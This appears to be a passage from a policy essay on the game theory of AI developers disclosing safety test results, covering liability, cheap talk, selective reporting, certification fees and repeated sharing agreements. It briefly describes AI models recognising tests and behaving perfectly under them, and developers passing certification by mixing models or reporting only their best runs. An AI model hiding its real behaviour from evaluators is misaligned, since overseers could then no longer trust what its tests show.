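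Sometimes only the customer can limit the damage, for example by refusing the agent access to important files. Extra testing under voluntary disclosure then tends to be wasted, because developers hide the results that would have prompted customers to act. Bar-Gill and Porat allow one exception, where a developer's silence itself leads customers to take precautions. A house buyer might treat the whole property for termites because the seller hasn't mentioned any, and a cautious customer might likewise restrict a silent developer's agent.

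They also propose a compromise in which the seller must disclose what it knows, but only after the contract is final. The seller has more reason to investigate than under ordinary compulsory disclosure, and the buyer still learns about the fault in time to limit the damage. The rule suits houses better than AI models. A customer with a monthly subscription can cancel after learning of a fault, so the developer has no more reason to investigate than under ordinary compulsory disclosure. A warning after the sale may also come too late if the model can help someone make a toxin.

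### If liability depends on what the developer knew

A court may treat a developer more harshly for releasing a model with a known fault than for releasing one with a fault it had never noticed. That seems fair, but it can discourage testing, because finding a fault can increase the developer's liability if it still releases the model.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a fault that will do harm worth 100. A test costs 2 and always finds the fault, and a repair costs 5. Testing, and repairing if necessary, costs 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 on average.

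| The developer pays for | Expected cost if it doesn't test | Expected cost if it tests and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm its model does | 20 | 3 |
| Harm from faults it knew about | 0 | 3 |
| Harm from faults that a careful developer would have found | 20 | 3 |

Only the second rule discourages the test. The third, however, requires a court to decide which tests a careful developer would have run, and there may be no settled answer in a field this new.

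Polinsky and Shavell find that if firms must compensate customers for all harm, it doesn't matter whether disclosure is compulsory. Customers ignore the risk because they will be compensated, and the firm's price reflects what it has learned about its own liability. If customers can take precautions, the firm has a reason to publish bad news, provided that careless customers lose their right to compensation. For example, a developer that must pay for files its AI agent deletes will want customers to know what conditions lead the agent to delete them. These results don't hold if the harm is larger than the developer can pay.

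Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product, so firms take enough care to avoid paying. Polinsky and Shavell's conclusions are then the same as with no liability, and either disclosure rule may be better. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* similarly finds that the choice between compulsory disclosure and liability after the event depends on whether the firm faces substantial liability for a consumer's harm.

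The law can also penalise concealment instead of the harm. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller that only sometimes has information and may have to pay for withholding it. A simple version shows how such penalties can fail to work as intended. Suppose 75% of developers have a result, and a developer that hides a bad result expects to refund a share D of what its buyers overpaid.

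| Expected refund, D | Developers hide results below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Above 1 | Nothing hidden |

A moderate penalty for hiding test results, paid to buyers as a refund, leads more developers to hide them. Buyers pay more for a silent developer's model because they may get a refund, which makes silence attractive to developers with slightly better results than those who were already silent. Hiding results stops being profitable only when the expected refund exceeds the full amount that buyers overpay.

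The penalty for concealing results also reduces testing. In a market where nobody tests, it lowers the value of a secret test from 1/8 to (1 − D)/8. A penalty large enough to end concealment therefore also leaves developers no reason to test, unless the test helps them fix the model.

### When the law requires testing

If developers must test, a duty to disclose can't deter them from testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough. In the United States, for example, bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test for fire but not for toxic smoke. An AI regulator has a harder task, because it would have to name the dangers of models that nobody has built yet. It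 would also have to judge effort, since a developer could meet the requirement with a small red team that gives up early.

Compulsory testing may still be worthwhile because it rewards developers for building safer products. In Golding's example, a firm can pay about 0.016 to raise average quality from 0.5 to 0.75. Tests cost about 0.2 and are inconclusive a quarter of the time. Without tests, buyers can't see the improvement, so no firm pays for it. A firm that improved and tested its product would lose about 0.03, although society would gain as much. If the government requires every firm to test, every firm improves its product, and society gains about 0.03 per product. But if the test costs 0.25, the requirement makes society slightly worse off.

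### Running many tests and reporting the best

A developer that must run a test may be able to choose which one, or run several and report only the best result. If a weak safeguard has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20. The developer could then truthfully announce that the safeguard passed "an independent red-team exercise", but this would be almost no evidence that the safeguard works.

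*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates companies that each publish their best score so far, so published scores can rise by luck but never fall. If a model's true score is 70 and each measurement has a typical error of 3 points, the best of ten measurements averages about 74.6.

The simulation also compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions and weightings stay hidden. Six simulated AI companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work over 40 monthly rounds, and learn from their scores what the benchmarks reward. Making the benchmarks private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. This result depends on assumptions about what customers need and how benchmarks score it, and the researchers offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. Still, it suggests that secrecy alone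 can't fix a benchmark that rewards the wrong things.

Buyers who know that developers choose which results to share will discount those results, even when a developer is honest. Suppose that buyers expect a developer to run four tests, and it runs three and passes them all. It can't prove that there was no fourth test, so buyers assume that it ran one and failed. To be believed, it has to run the fourth test. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models this situation and finds that a researcher whose effort is hidden must do more research, discloses all of it in equilibrium, and ends up worse off than if others could see the effort. The extra research can benefit society, so forcing the researcher to disclose can do harm by reducing it. Henry also identifies cases in which the researcher withholds evidence, and compulsory disclosure looks better in those.

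Registration would make it harder for a developer to hide tests it has run. Before running a test, the developer would record its method and pass mark in a register that outsiders can read. If it registered 20 tests and reported one pass, buyers would ask about the other 19.

Drug companies must register trials, and they can't sell a new drug without testing it, so they can't avoid disclosure by not testing. US rules that Polinsky and Shavell quote also require companies investigating a new drug to report animal tests that suggest a significant risk to people. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites clinical trials and aviation as fields where compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting have kept information more reliable than private incentives would have.

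A register of AI safety tests would be easier to cheat than a register of drug trials. A large drug trial needs hospitals and patients, so it is hard to run in secret, but a developer can run a safety test on its own computers overnight, see the score, and then register the test as if it had not yet been run. To prevent this, the register would have to require either evidence of when the developer first ran the test, such as computer logs, or a test that the developer had never seen.

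Developers can also choose a test that reveals little. In the first example, a secret test that measures safety exactly was worth 1/8 to a developer when nobody else tested. A test that shows only whether safety is above 1/2 is also worth 1/8, because half of all models pass and those that pass have an average safety of 3/4, so a developer has no reason to pay more for the exact score. If silence becomes more suspicious and the price of a silent developer's model falls to 1/3, the developer's preferred pass mark also falls to 1/3, so growing suspicion can lead to easier tests.

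In a more general model, *Test Design* similarly finds that simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a planner acting for society would set a higher standard. A certifier with no competitors would also set a higher standard, but fewer sellers would take its test.

A developer may prefer a tougher test if the result will be public whatever happens. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) studies firms that choose how tough a reviewer to face before launching a product. Passing a tough test greatly raises customers' opinion of the product. A firm that can change its price gains more from a tough test, because it can charge more after a pass and limit the damage after a failure by charging less.

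### When an unsafe model is worth submitting

Suppose a developer can't sell a model until it passes an official test. The market is worth 100 to the developer, each application costs 3, and an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. A developer that knows its model is unsafe still expects to make 0.05 × 100 − 3 = 2 by applying once. If it can keep applying until the model passes, it will need 20 attempts on average, at a total cost of 60, so it expects to make 40.

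*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a condition for regulators. An unsafe developer stays out only if its chance of passing is no higher than the entry fee divided by the most it could earn. In the example, the regulator must cut the false-pass rate to 3% or raise the fee to 5. In a larger market, where a model could earn 1,000, a fee of 3 would require a false-pass rate of at most 0.3%. A fee high enough to deter an unsafe developer in that market might also keep out a small developer with a safe model.

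A high enough fee also gives developers a reason to test their own models first. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that safe models pass 80% of the time. With a fee of 3, it would apply whether or not the model was safe, so it would gain nothing by finding out first. With a fee of 10, it would apply only if the model were safe, and it would pay up to 2.5 to find out beforehand.

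Singh and colleagues also show how a provider might pass by combining models that would each fail. Say a regulator requires a service to refuse at least 60% of harmful chemistry requests and at least 60% of harmful hacking requests. One model refuses 90% of the chemistry requests and 50% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. A service that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 70% of each kind and passes. An attacker who is refused can ask again until the request reaches the model that is weaker on that kind of request.

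One paper proves that a regulator can keep out every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant services also counts as non-compliant. Checklists with a separate threshold for each danger usually fail this condition. The regulator can ban the mixtures too, but will then exclude some providers that meet the original rule. It could instead set one threshold for a weighted average across dangers, which satisfies the condition but lets strong protection against hacking make up for weak protection against chemical weapons.

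Singh and colleagues tested whether their method can separate compliant models from noncompliant ones, using two models that classify birds as land or water species. One often relied on the background of the picture, which the hypothetical regulator had forbidden. Entry cost 15, and each model's permitted earnings grew with the evidence that it followed the rule, up to a limit of 250. The compliant model reached the limit, and the other never earned back its fee. The experiment supports the statistical method, but the theory also assumes that providers know whether they comply and stay out when they expect to lose money. A developer that has avoided testing its own model may not know whether it complies.

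## When a rival believes a warning

A rival may not believe a test result that a developer shares. When the developer of the faulty coding agent shared its repair, the rival saved several months and the developer's expected winnings fell by 20. But if the developer gives only a vague warning that such agents are dangerous and need three more months of testing, a rival that complies falls behind, and the developer might gain 20. The developer gains this whether or not the danger is real, so the rival has to consider whether the developer would have sent the same warning if its tests had found nothing.

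This problem can arise even when the sender is sincere. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified competing by suggesting that AI is safer in their hands than in someone else's. A developer that thinks this way might believe its own warning and also think its rival should be the one to slow down.

### How exaggeration weakens a warning

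Say both developers think there is a 20% chance that a new training method is dangerous. The sender has a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. In 100 such cases, the test would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 8 of the 80 safe ones. If the sender warns only when the test flags a model, 18 of its 26 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the probability of danger to 69%.

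If the sender also warns in half of the 74 cases where its test found nothing, it adds 37 warnings, only one of them correct. A warning then raises the probability that the model is dangerous to 19/63, or 30%. A rival that slows down only when this probability is above 50% would act on an honest sender's warnings but ignore this sender's, even in the 18 cases where the test flagged a dangerous model.

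| How often the sender warns after finding nothing | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|
| Never | 69% |
| One time in seven | 50% |
| Half the time | 30% |
| Always | 20% |

The rival can't see how often the sender exaggerates, so it has to infer this from the sender's incentives. If each believed warning raises the sender's payoff by 20 and lying carries no penalty, the sender will warn every time. The rival will expect this and ignore every warning, so even an honest developer can't convince it of a real danger.

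### What a developer can convey without proof

Economists call claims "cheap talk" when they don't directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such claims are sometimes credible but don't generally lead to efficient outcomes. How much the claims convey depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) formalized this idea. Suppose the sender knows how long the rival ought to delay its launch, which is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 10 months. The rival wants to delay for exactly that long, while the sender wants it to delay half a month longer. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one it prefers.

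The sender can credibly report a broad category but not an exact number. If the rival believed exact numbers, a sender that knew the right delay was 4 months would say 4.5. In one equilibrium, the sender says that the problem is minor (below 1.3 months), moderate (1.3 to 4.7 months) or severe (above 4.7 months), and the rival delays for the average of the category, which is 0.7, 3 or 7.3 months. The sender that wants 4.5 months now truthfully reports a moderate problem, because 3 months is the closest delay it can get.

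As interests diverge, fewer categories remain credible.

| How much longer the sender wants the rival to delay than the rival does | Largest possible number of categories |
|---|---|
| 0.1 months | 7 |
| 0.5 months | 3 |
| 1 month | 2 |
| 2.5 months or more | 1 |

With only one category, the message conveys nothing. Dean (2017) derives the condition behind these numbers in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*. If b is the extra delay the sender wants, n categories are possible only when 2bn(n − 1) is less than the full range, here 10 months. Dean also points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores everything the sender says.

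The model applies to AI developers only if the sender would not want its rival to delay too long. A long delay might be unwelcome if, for example, it let a less careful third developer overtake them both. In a two-company race for a single prize, the sender probably wants the longest delay it can get, which would make unsupported warnings worthless.

Cheap talk works better when developers announce their own intentions and nobody gains by misleading the others. In an example of Dean's, villagers can catch their prey only if they all hunt, and each privately knows how much effort hunting would take. The catch is worth 1 to each villager, and each villager's effort, measured on the same scale, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to slightly above 1. Nobody hunts if they can't talk first, but if they can, each says "yes" when the effort is at most 1, and they hunt if everyone says yes. Two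 developers could agree the same way to pause for joint safety work if neither would gain by continuing while the other paused, but in a race one of them usually would.

Lying is also often risky or difficult. A rival might expose the lie, or the sender might have to fabricate data. If a false warning gains the sender 20 but has a 25% chance of being exposed, lying leaves the sender worse off on average when the loss from exposure is more than 80.

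Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds that when lying costs are smaller, senders exaggerate instead of reporting honestly. A developer whose finding deserves a 4 out of 10 for severity might call it a 5. The rival expects this and reads the 5 as a 4, so it isn't systematically deceived. But it would also read an honest 4 as something milder, so the developer has to exaggerate to convey the true severity.

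This inflation does the most harm at the top of the scale, because a rival most needs to recognise the gravest warnings. Developers with findings of 9, 9.5 and 10 may all report a 10, the highest number available, so the rival can't tell them apart. Kartik shows that some of this blurring remains however strong the deterrent to lying is, though it shrinks as the deterrent grows.

### Early warnings in a race between two developers

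*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies almost exactly this problem. In its model, two developers each have a private early warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other. Google has a real system of this kind and reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" after improving at cyberattack tasks, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*.

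The model assumes that a race can make a warning look like manipulation. Strong evidence of danger won't lead to joint action if each developer suspects the other of exaggerating it. The paper's abstract gives no figures for the two results that follow, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Fear of falling behind in the race can lead developers to set their thresholds for action too high. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and prevents an accident in which the developer would lose 100. A developer that runs the project alone also falls behind and loses another 80, so it will act alone only if it thinks an accident is more than 90% likely. If both developers ran the project, neither would fall behind, and both would be better off whenever the probability was above 10%. If both believe an honest warning that puts the probability at 69%, neither acts, even though both would be better off acting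 together.

The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis usually means that a system's present state depends on its past, so developers already racing may need stronger evidence to stop than they would have needed to stay out of the race.

Pooling evidence could lead developers to stop racing. If both developers' tests flag the same training method, and the tests make independent errors, the combined probability of danger is 95%, which is high enough for either to stop even if the other continues. But if one developer is known to warn half the time when it has found nothing, its warning raises the other's estimate only from 69% to 80%, and both keep racing.

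A developer can also undermine trust by disclosing selectively to make a warning sound more severe. For example, a sender might run ten independent tests, each with the error rates above, and show its rival only one alarming result. The rival can verify that the result is real, but a safe model has a 65% chance of failing at least one of the ten tests. A rival that suspects the sender of choosing the worst result should therefore raise its estimate only from 20% to 28%. If it saw all ten results and nine were clean, it would conclude that the method was almost certainly safe.

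The paper concludes that for a warning to be as credible as possible, rivals must be close to verifying the evidence themselves. This is a problem for a leading developer, which may discover a danger in a kind of model that its rivals can't yet build. Its warning would then come early enough to be useful but would be hard for them to check. Rivals that are nearly level can check it more easily, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that close competitors are also the most tempted to cut corners.

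The paper also examines whether current warning systems are "strategy-proof", meaning that no developer can gain by misreporting. It proposes a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming is when an AI covertly pursues its own aims.

A common score would help only if developers agreed on what it should trigger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models released in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as "High" risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities, so the result triggered nothing under that policy. A rival may therefore believe a warning that a model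 reached "High" and still have no rule for how to respond.

### When both sides believe the warning and still race

Tan's model, first posted in December 2025, suggests that even a "warning shot", a limited disaster that everyone would see, might not stop a winner-takes-all race between AI developers. Some people expect such a disaster to shock developers into cooperating, and nobody would have to trust a competitor's account of it.

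Two sides compete to launch an AI system worth V to whichever launches first. Launching costs I. The system works safely with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each side D. The payoffs are

- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the side that launches
- −(1 − π)D for the other side

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a side launches or lets its rival launch, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A side therefore launches as soon as V exceeds I/π, however bad the disaster would be. But launching has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because both sides rush to launch a system they expect to leave them worse off. The table shows what happens when I is 10.

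| What both sides believe | They race to launch if V is above | Launching has a positive expected payoff if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs each side 100, and the system is 50% likely to be safe | 20 | 120 |
| Disaster costs each side 200, and the system is 50% likely to be safe | 20 | 220 |
| Disaster costs each side 100, and the system is 25% likely to be safe | 40 | 340 |

A warning shot that doubles the estimated cost of a disaster leaves the first threshold at 20. It can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a side thinks its own system is 50% likely to be safe and its rival's 45%. It then believes that launching first reduces the risk of disaster, which lowers its threshold to 10 when a disaster costs 100 and to zero when a disaster costs 200. At a threshold of zero, it would launch even for a worthless prize.

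The third row of the table qualifies Tan's conclusion. A warning that makes both sides less confident that the system will work safely does raise the threshold, from 20 to 40, because a system that fails brings no prize. Most safety test results are of this kind, since they provide more information about how likely a model is to go wrong than about how bad the consequences would be. The effect may still be too small to matter if the prize is large.

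The cancellation also depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will launch with the same chance of disaster. Tan contrasts this with the model of Abraham and colleagues, in which a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. That model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's the race is already under way and each side assumes the other will continue. A believed warning could therefore still lead to restraint if it also convinced each side that the other would stop.

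Tan argues that a warning shot will be effective only if it leads to rules that change the payoffs. Such rules could, for example, make developers share their winnings or post a deposit that they forfeit if they launch without a safety certificate. In the first row's example, the losing side would have to receive about 45% of the prize before the race stopped causing launches earlier than is best for the two sides together.

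*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar worry with a less extreme race model, in which each developer counts only its own share of the danger. Requiring every developer to devote 25% of its effort to safety lowers the racing risk from 75% to about 54%, but the risk would be about 4% if they coordinated their pace. A rival might therefore respond to a warning with more safety work but still not slow down enough.

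### Giving the rival a reason to believe

A warning is easier to believe if it comes with a test that the rival can run on its own model, which may take the rival a day instead of three months. Even the exaggerated warning from earlier, which raised the probability of danger to 30%, could be worth a day's work. If the test then flags the rival's model, the probability rises to 80%; otherwise it falls to 5%. A sender also gains little from a false warning that wastes only a day of its rival's time.

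If a rival reruns the test and its model recognises it, the rival might see the model behave perfectly and wrongly conclude that the sender had exaggerated. Evaluators still struggle with models that recognise tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some tests, such as a working procedure for making a toxin, are also too dangerous to share.

If the danger appears only in the sender's model, the sender can let its rival inspect that model. The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating would provide such access, but only to models already on sale. Access to an unreleased model would make an early warning more convincing but also show how close the sender is to launching. Like Emery-Xu and colleagues, Tan finds that this knowledge can calm a race when the competitor is far from launching, but may lead the side that is behind to rush out an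 unsafe system when a launch is close.

A developer can also show that it takes its warning seriously by delaying its own release. Suppose the delay lowers its payoff by 30, including the effect of falling behind other companies, while a slower rival raises its payoff by 20. If the training method is dangerous, the delay also lets the developer repair its model and avoid an accident that would lower its payoff by 100.

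| | Sender's test flagged the method | Sender's test found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 69% | 3% |
| Gain from a slower rival | 20 | 20 |
| Expected accident loss avoided | 69 | 3 |
| Cost of delaying its own release | −30 | −30 |
| **Net gain from warning and delaying** | **59** | **−7** |

Only a developer whose test flagged the method gains by warning and delaying, so the rival can believe a warning that comes with a delay. This works if the delay lowers the developer's payoff by between about 23 and 89. A smaller loss would make it worthwhile to fake a warning, and a larger one would deter honest developers too.

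The sacrifice need not improve safety. Kartik cites Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) on "burned money", a cost that a sender imposes on itself and that is the same whatever it knows. They find that burning money can make full honesty possible if the sender can burn enough. A developer could, for instance, give a large sum to charity when it issues a warning. The donation would be convincing if slowing the rival is worth more to the developer when the danger is real, as it would be if an accident at the rival would also hurt the developer. If the warning is correct, though, money lost by delaying isn't wasted.

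Developers have mostly asked for restraint that would apply to everyone. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers are urging governments and rivals to impose limits across the field. A sincere developer would do this if slowing down alone would hurt it too much, but asking takes little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. The same article reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the company rather than contribute to what he saw as a dangerous race with OpenAI. Giving up a job is a greater sacrifice and so a stronger signal, though it shows one employee's beliefs, not the company's test results.

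A costly step can show only that the sender believes its warning. In the example, 31% of honest warnings are false alarms because the test sometimes flags safe models, so a rival convinced of the sender's sincerity should still ask how accurate the test is.

A delay isn't always a sacrifice, either. The developer of the faulty coding agent had already postponed its launch by three months, so it could present a delay it couldn't avoid as proof of good faith, just when it had most to gain from slowing its rival. A developer might also announce a delay, wait for its rival to slow down and then launch after all. The rival can rely on the delay only if going back on it would be difficult or expensive.

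## Promises made before the results are known, and repeated dealings

Like a promise to delay a launch, a promise to share test results can fail because the developer may mean it when it signs but want to break it after seeing the results. A court can sometimes enforce the promise. Otherwise, two developers may still keep their promises if they expect to deal with each other again, or if neither can get the other's results without handing over its own.

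### Agreeing before the test and regretting it afterwards

Suppose two developers are about to test new models. Each has an 80% chance of finding a minor problem and a 20% chance of finding a severe one. Sharing a minor problem lowers the developer's own payoff by 1 and raises the other developer's by 2. Sharing a severe problem lowers its own payoff by 10 and raises the other's by 20. For simplicity, a developer gains nothing from its own reports.

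Before testing, each developer expects to lose 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 by promising to share its results, and to gain 5.6 from the other's promise, so both gain by signing. After testing, a developer that has found a severe problem must lose 10 by sharing its results in exchange for a report worth 5.6 on average, so it would want to leave the agreement.

If developers could decide case by case, after seeing their results, whether to take part, those with severe problems would stay out, and their results are the most useful to share. Those with minor problems would still exchange results, but both developers have minor problems only 64% of the time, so each would gain 0.64 on average instead of 2.8.

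Goltsman and Pavlov (2012), in *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly*, point out that in most economic models of information sharing, firms decide whether to share before they learn their costs. One exception is *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990), in which players already have private information and can make verifiable statements before the game begins. The paper gives conditions under which the players reveal everything, and examples of games in which they do and don't.

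*Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) compares the two timings in a single model of two competing firms. The last column of the table applies when each firm expects the other to have information.

| What firms learn, and how they compete | Would they commit in advance to disclose it? | Without a commitment, do they disclose it once they know? |
|---|---|---|
| Their own costs, competing on quantity | Yes | Yes |
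| Demand in the whole market, competing on price | Yes | Yes |
| Demand in the whole market, competing on quantity | No | Nearly always |
| Their own costs, competing on price | No | Seldom, if the products are close substitutes |

In the third row, firms would commit to silence if they could, but disclose nearly everything if they can't. A firm that has committed to silence stays silent whatever it learns, so its rival can infer nothing from the silence. Without the commitment, the rival wonders what a silent firm is hiding, and unravelling begins. A commitment can therefore reduce sharing as well as increase it. For example, an AI developer might adopt a policy before any testing that it will never discuss results with competitors. If rivals believed that it would keep to the policy even after a good result, they could infer nothing from its silence.

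The third row can also be a prisoner's dilemma like the one Vives found, in which both firms would earn more under a binding agreement to disclose. Darrough finds that this happens only if the firms' products differ enough, scoring below about 0.83 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect substitutes). The leading AI models may be too similar to meet this condition, though firms in Darrough's model can't use the information they receive to repair a dangerous product.

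A firm may gain from a commitment even if it gets nothing in return. Pae (2002) models a monopolist that later faces a new competitor. The firm does best by committing in advance to disclose what it knows about demand and its own costs, because keeping this information private gives it incentives that harm it over time. An AI developer that might later want to hide a result could similarly be tempted to put off an important test until after launch, and a commitment to share would remove one reason for the delay.

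*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which a fully informed receiver would take all the sender's gains, as a buyer could if it knew the lowest price a supplier would accept. In these cases, the sender can do as well without committing beforehand, by choosing what to disclose after it learns its information. But some equilibria leave the sender worse off than if it had no evidence to show, so a commitment might still help it avoid those.

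An agreement also has to cover which tests are run. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender starts out not knowing the truth and privately chooses which experiments to run, so it can depart from a plan in what it looks for as well as in what it reveals. A promise to share every result, like a legal duty to disclose, can therefore lead a developer to skip a test that might produce embarrassing results.

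### How future exchanges can enforce a promise

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two developers each get 1 if both share their test results and 0 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets −1 and the other gets 2. Both withhold if they play a single round. The game can also be repeated every period, with new models and new results each time.

The outcome depends on how much the players value future payoffs. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. It is below 1 because later payoffs are worth less and the dealings may end before the next period.

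Suppose each developer shares until it catches the other withholding, and then never shares again. Game theorists call this strategy a "grim trigger". Sharing forever is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

If the other developer sees a breach immediately, withholding brings 2 in the first period and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2.

If the other developer sees the breach only after four periods, the one that withholds receives 2 in each of those periods, for a discounted total of 2(1 − δ⁴)/(1 − δ). Sharing is then at least as good only if δ⁴ ≥ 1/2, which requires δ to be at least about 0.84.

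Detection may also be a matter of luck. Say that the other developer has a probability p of detecting the breach in each period. If V is the value of withholding until caught, then V = 2 + δ(1 − p)V, so V = 2/(1 − δ(1 − p)). Comparing this with 1/(1 − δ) gives the condition

δ ≥ 1/(1 + p).

| When the other developer detects a breach | Lowest discount factor that sustains sharing |
|---|---|
| At once | 0.50 |
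| After two periods | 0.71 |
| After four periods | 0.84 |
| With probability 50% each period | 0.67 |
| With probability 25% each period | 0.80 |
| With probability 5% each period | 0.95 |

Ordinary impatience would rarely stop companies from meeting these conditions. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year and exchanges results every three months has a discount factor of about 0.98. But if there is also a 15% chance each quarter that the dealings will end, the factor falls to 0.83, which is too low to sustain sharing if breaches stay hidden for four quarters.

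The threat to stop sharing must also be credible. It is credible in one sense, because a developer that expects its rival to withhold results does best to withhold its own. But after a breach, both developers would gain by forgiving it and sharing again, and if they expect to do so, the threat will not deter either of them from withholding.

The developers might agree on a shorter punishment instead. If detection is immediate, a developer that breaches gains 1 now and loses 1 in each period without sharing. One period of punishment is never enough to deter a breach, because a loss next period weighs less than an equal gain today. Two periods are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. A shorter punishment also limits the harm to users, who are less safe while the developers withhold warnings from each other.

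### Why breaches are hard to detect

To a rival, a developer that finds a flaw and withholds the result looks much like one that found nothing. The rival may later discover the flaw through its own testing, a user's complaint or a former employee, but it still has to work out whether the developer knew. If the rival has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in a given period, and then a 50% chance of finding evidence that the developer knew, it has a 25% chance of detecting the withholding.

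The rival can also accuse an honest developer by mistake, perhaps because the developer's red team really did miss the flaw. Suppose there is a probability f each period that a mistaken accusation ends the exchange although both have shared everything. The condition for sharing becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + p − 2f).

With a detection rate p of 25% and a false accusation rate f of 5%, the lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.87. If f reaches 12.5%, half the detection rate, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Lowering the standard of proof for an accusation can therefore make an agreement harder to keep if it raises the number of false accusations too much.

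### What happens when the race will end

Suppose both developers know that their tenth exchange will be the last. Neither shares its results in the tenth, because there is no later exchange to lose. Withholding in the ninth then loses them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange. If the end date is uncertain, sharing can survive, but a higher chance that the next exchange won't happen lowers the discount factor.

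AI developers may expect this kind of end if they think one company will soon get so far ahead that it no longer needs the others' results. The company closest to that point has the least reason to protect the agreement.

The threat also works less well for important results. With a discount factor of 0.8, all future exchanges are worth δ/(1 − δ) = 4 to each developer. If a developer is sure to be caught, the prospect of losing them deters it from withholding a result when it would gain less than 4 by doing so. If the chance of detection is 25%, the expected loss is only 1. A developer that would lose 10 by sharing a severe problem would keep it secret in both cases. An agreement could therefore work for years while findings were minor, then fail when one developer found something serious.

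### Lessons from two models of a race

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine similar threats, but both model how fast firms develop AI, not whether firms share test results.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that risk disaster once the leader's capabilities exceed safety knowledge. They show that a grim trigger strategy can sustain restraint: both firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, and if either goes faster, both race forever. Provided the disaster risk never gets too high, the strategy works if and only if each firm earns more from permanent restraint than from permanent racing.

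The threat weakens if firms keep their newest models hidden until deployment. For example, suppose safety advances at half a firm's top speed and models stay hidden for six months. A firm that secretly starts racing will be three months of top-speed work ahead before its rival can react, and it will keep that lead. When the risk of disaster is low, restraint fails even if the delay is short. At intermediate risk, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. At high risk, it can last regardless of the delay, because secretly racing is too dangerous even for the firm that does it.

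Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems, could work inside the companies to track that progress.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can't restart once they stop, where the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither races past a certain point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If detection is delayed, the rival pulls ahead of the first firm to stop, and the danger continues. When detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

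They then suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. In one of their illustrative numerical examples, racing leads to disaster after an average of one unit of time (a year in the table), and each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop.

| Average time to learn that the other firm has stopped | What can happen if both are in fact willing to stop |
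|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | Both stop immediately, or neither ever stops |
| About 7 to 28 months | Neither ever stops |
| Less than about 7 months | Both can stop immediately again, and the chance that neither ever stops has an upper limit, which falls towards 30% as detection gets faster |

The middle row results from a temptation to wait and verify. If both firms are supposed to stop on the same day, one can keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. When news of a rival's actions travels slowly, waiting is risky because the firm may race into a disaster. Faster news lowers that risk, so neither firm stops as planned. With still faster news, a firm can stop first without losing much, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

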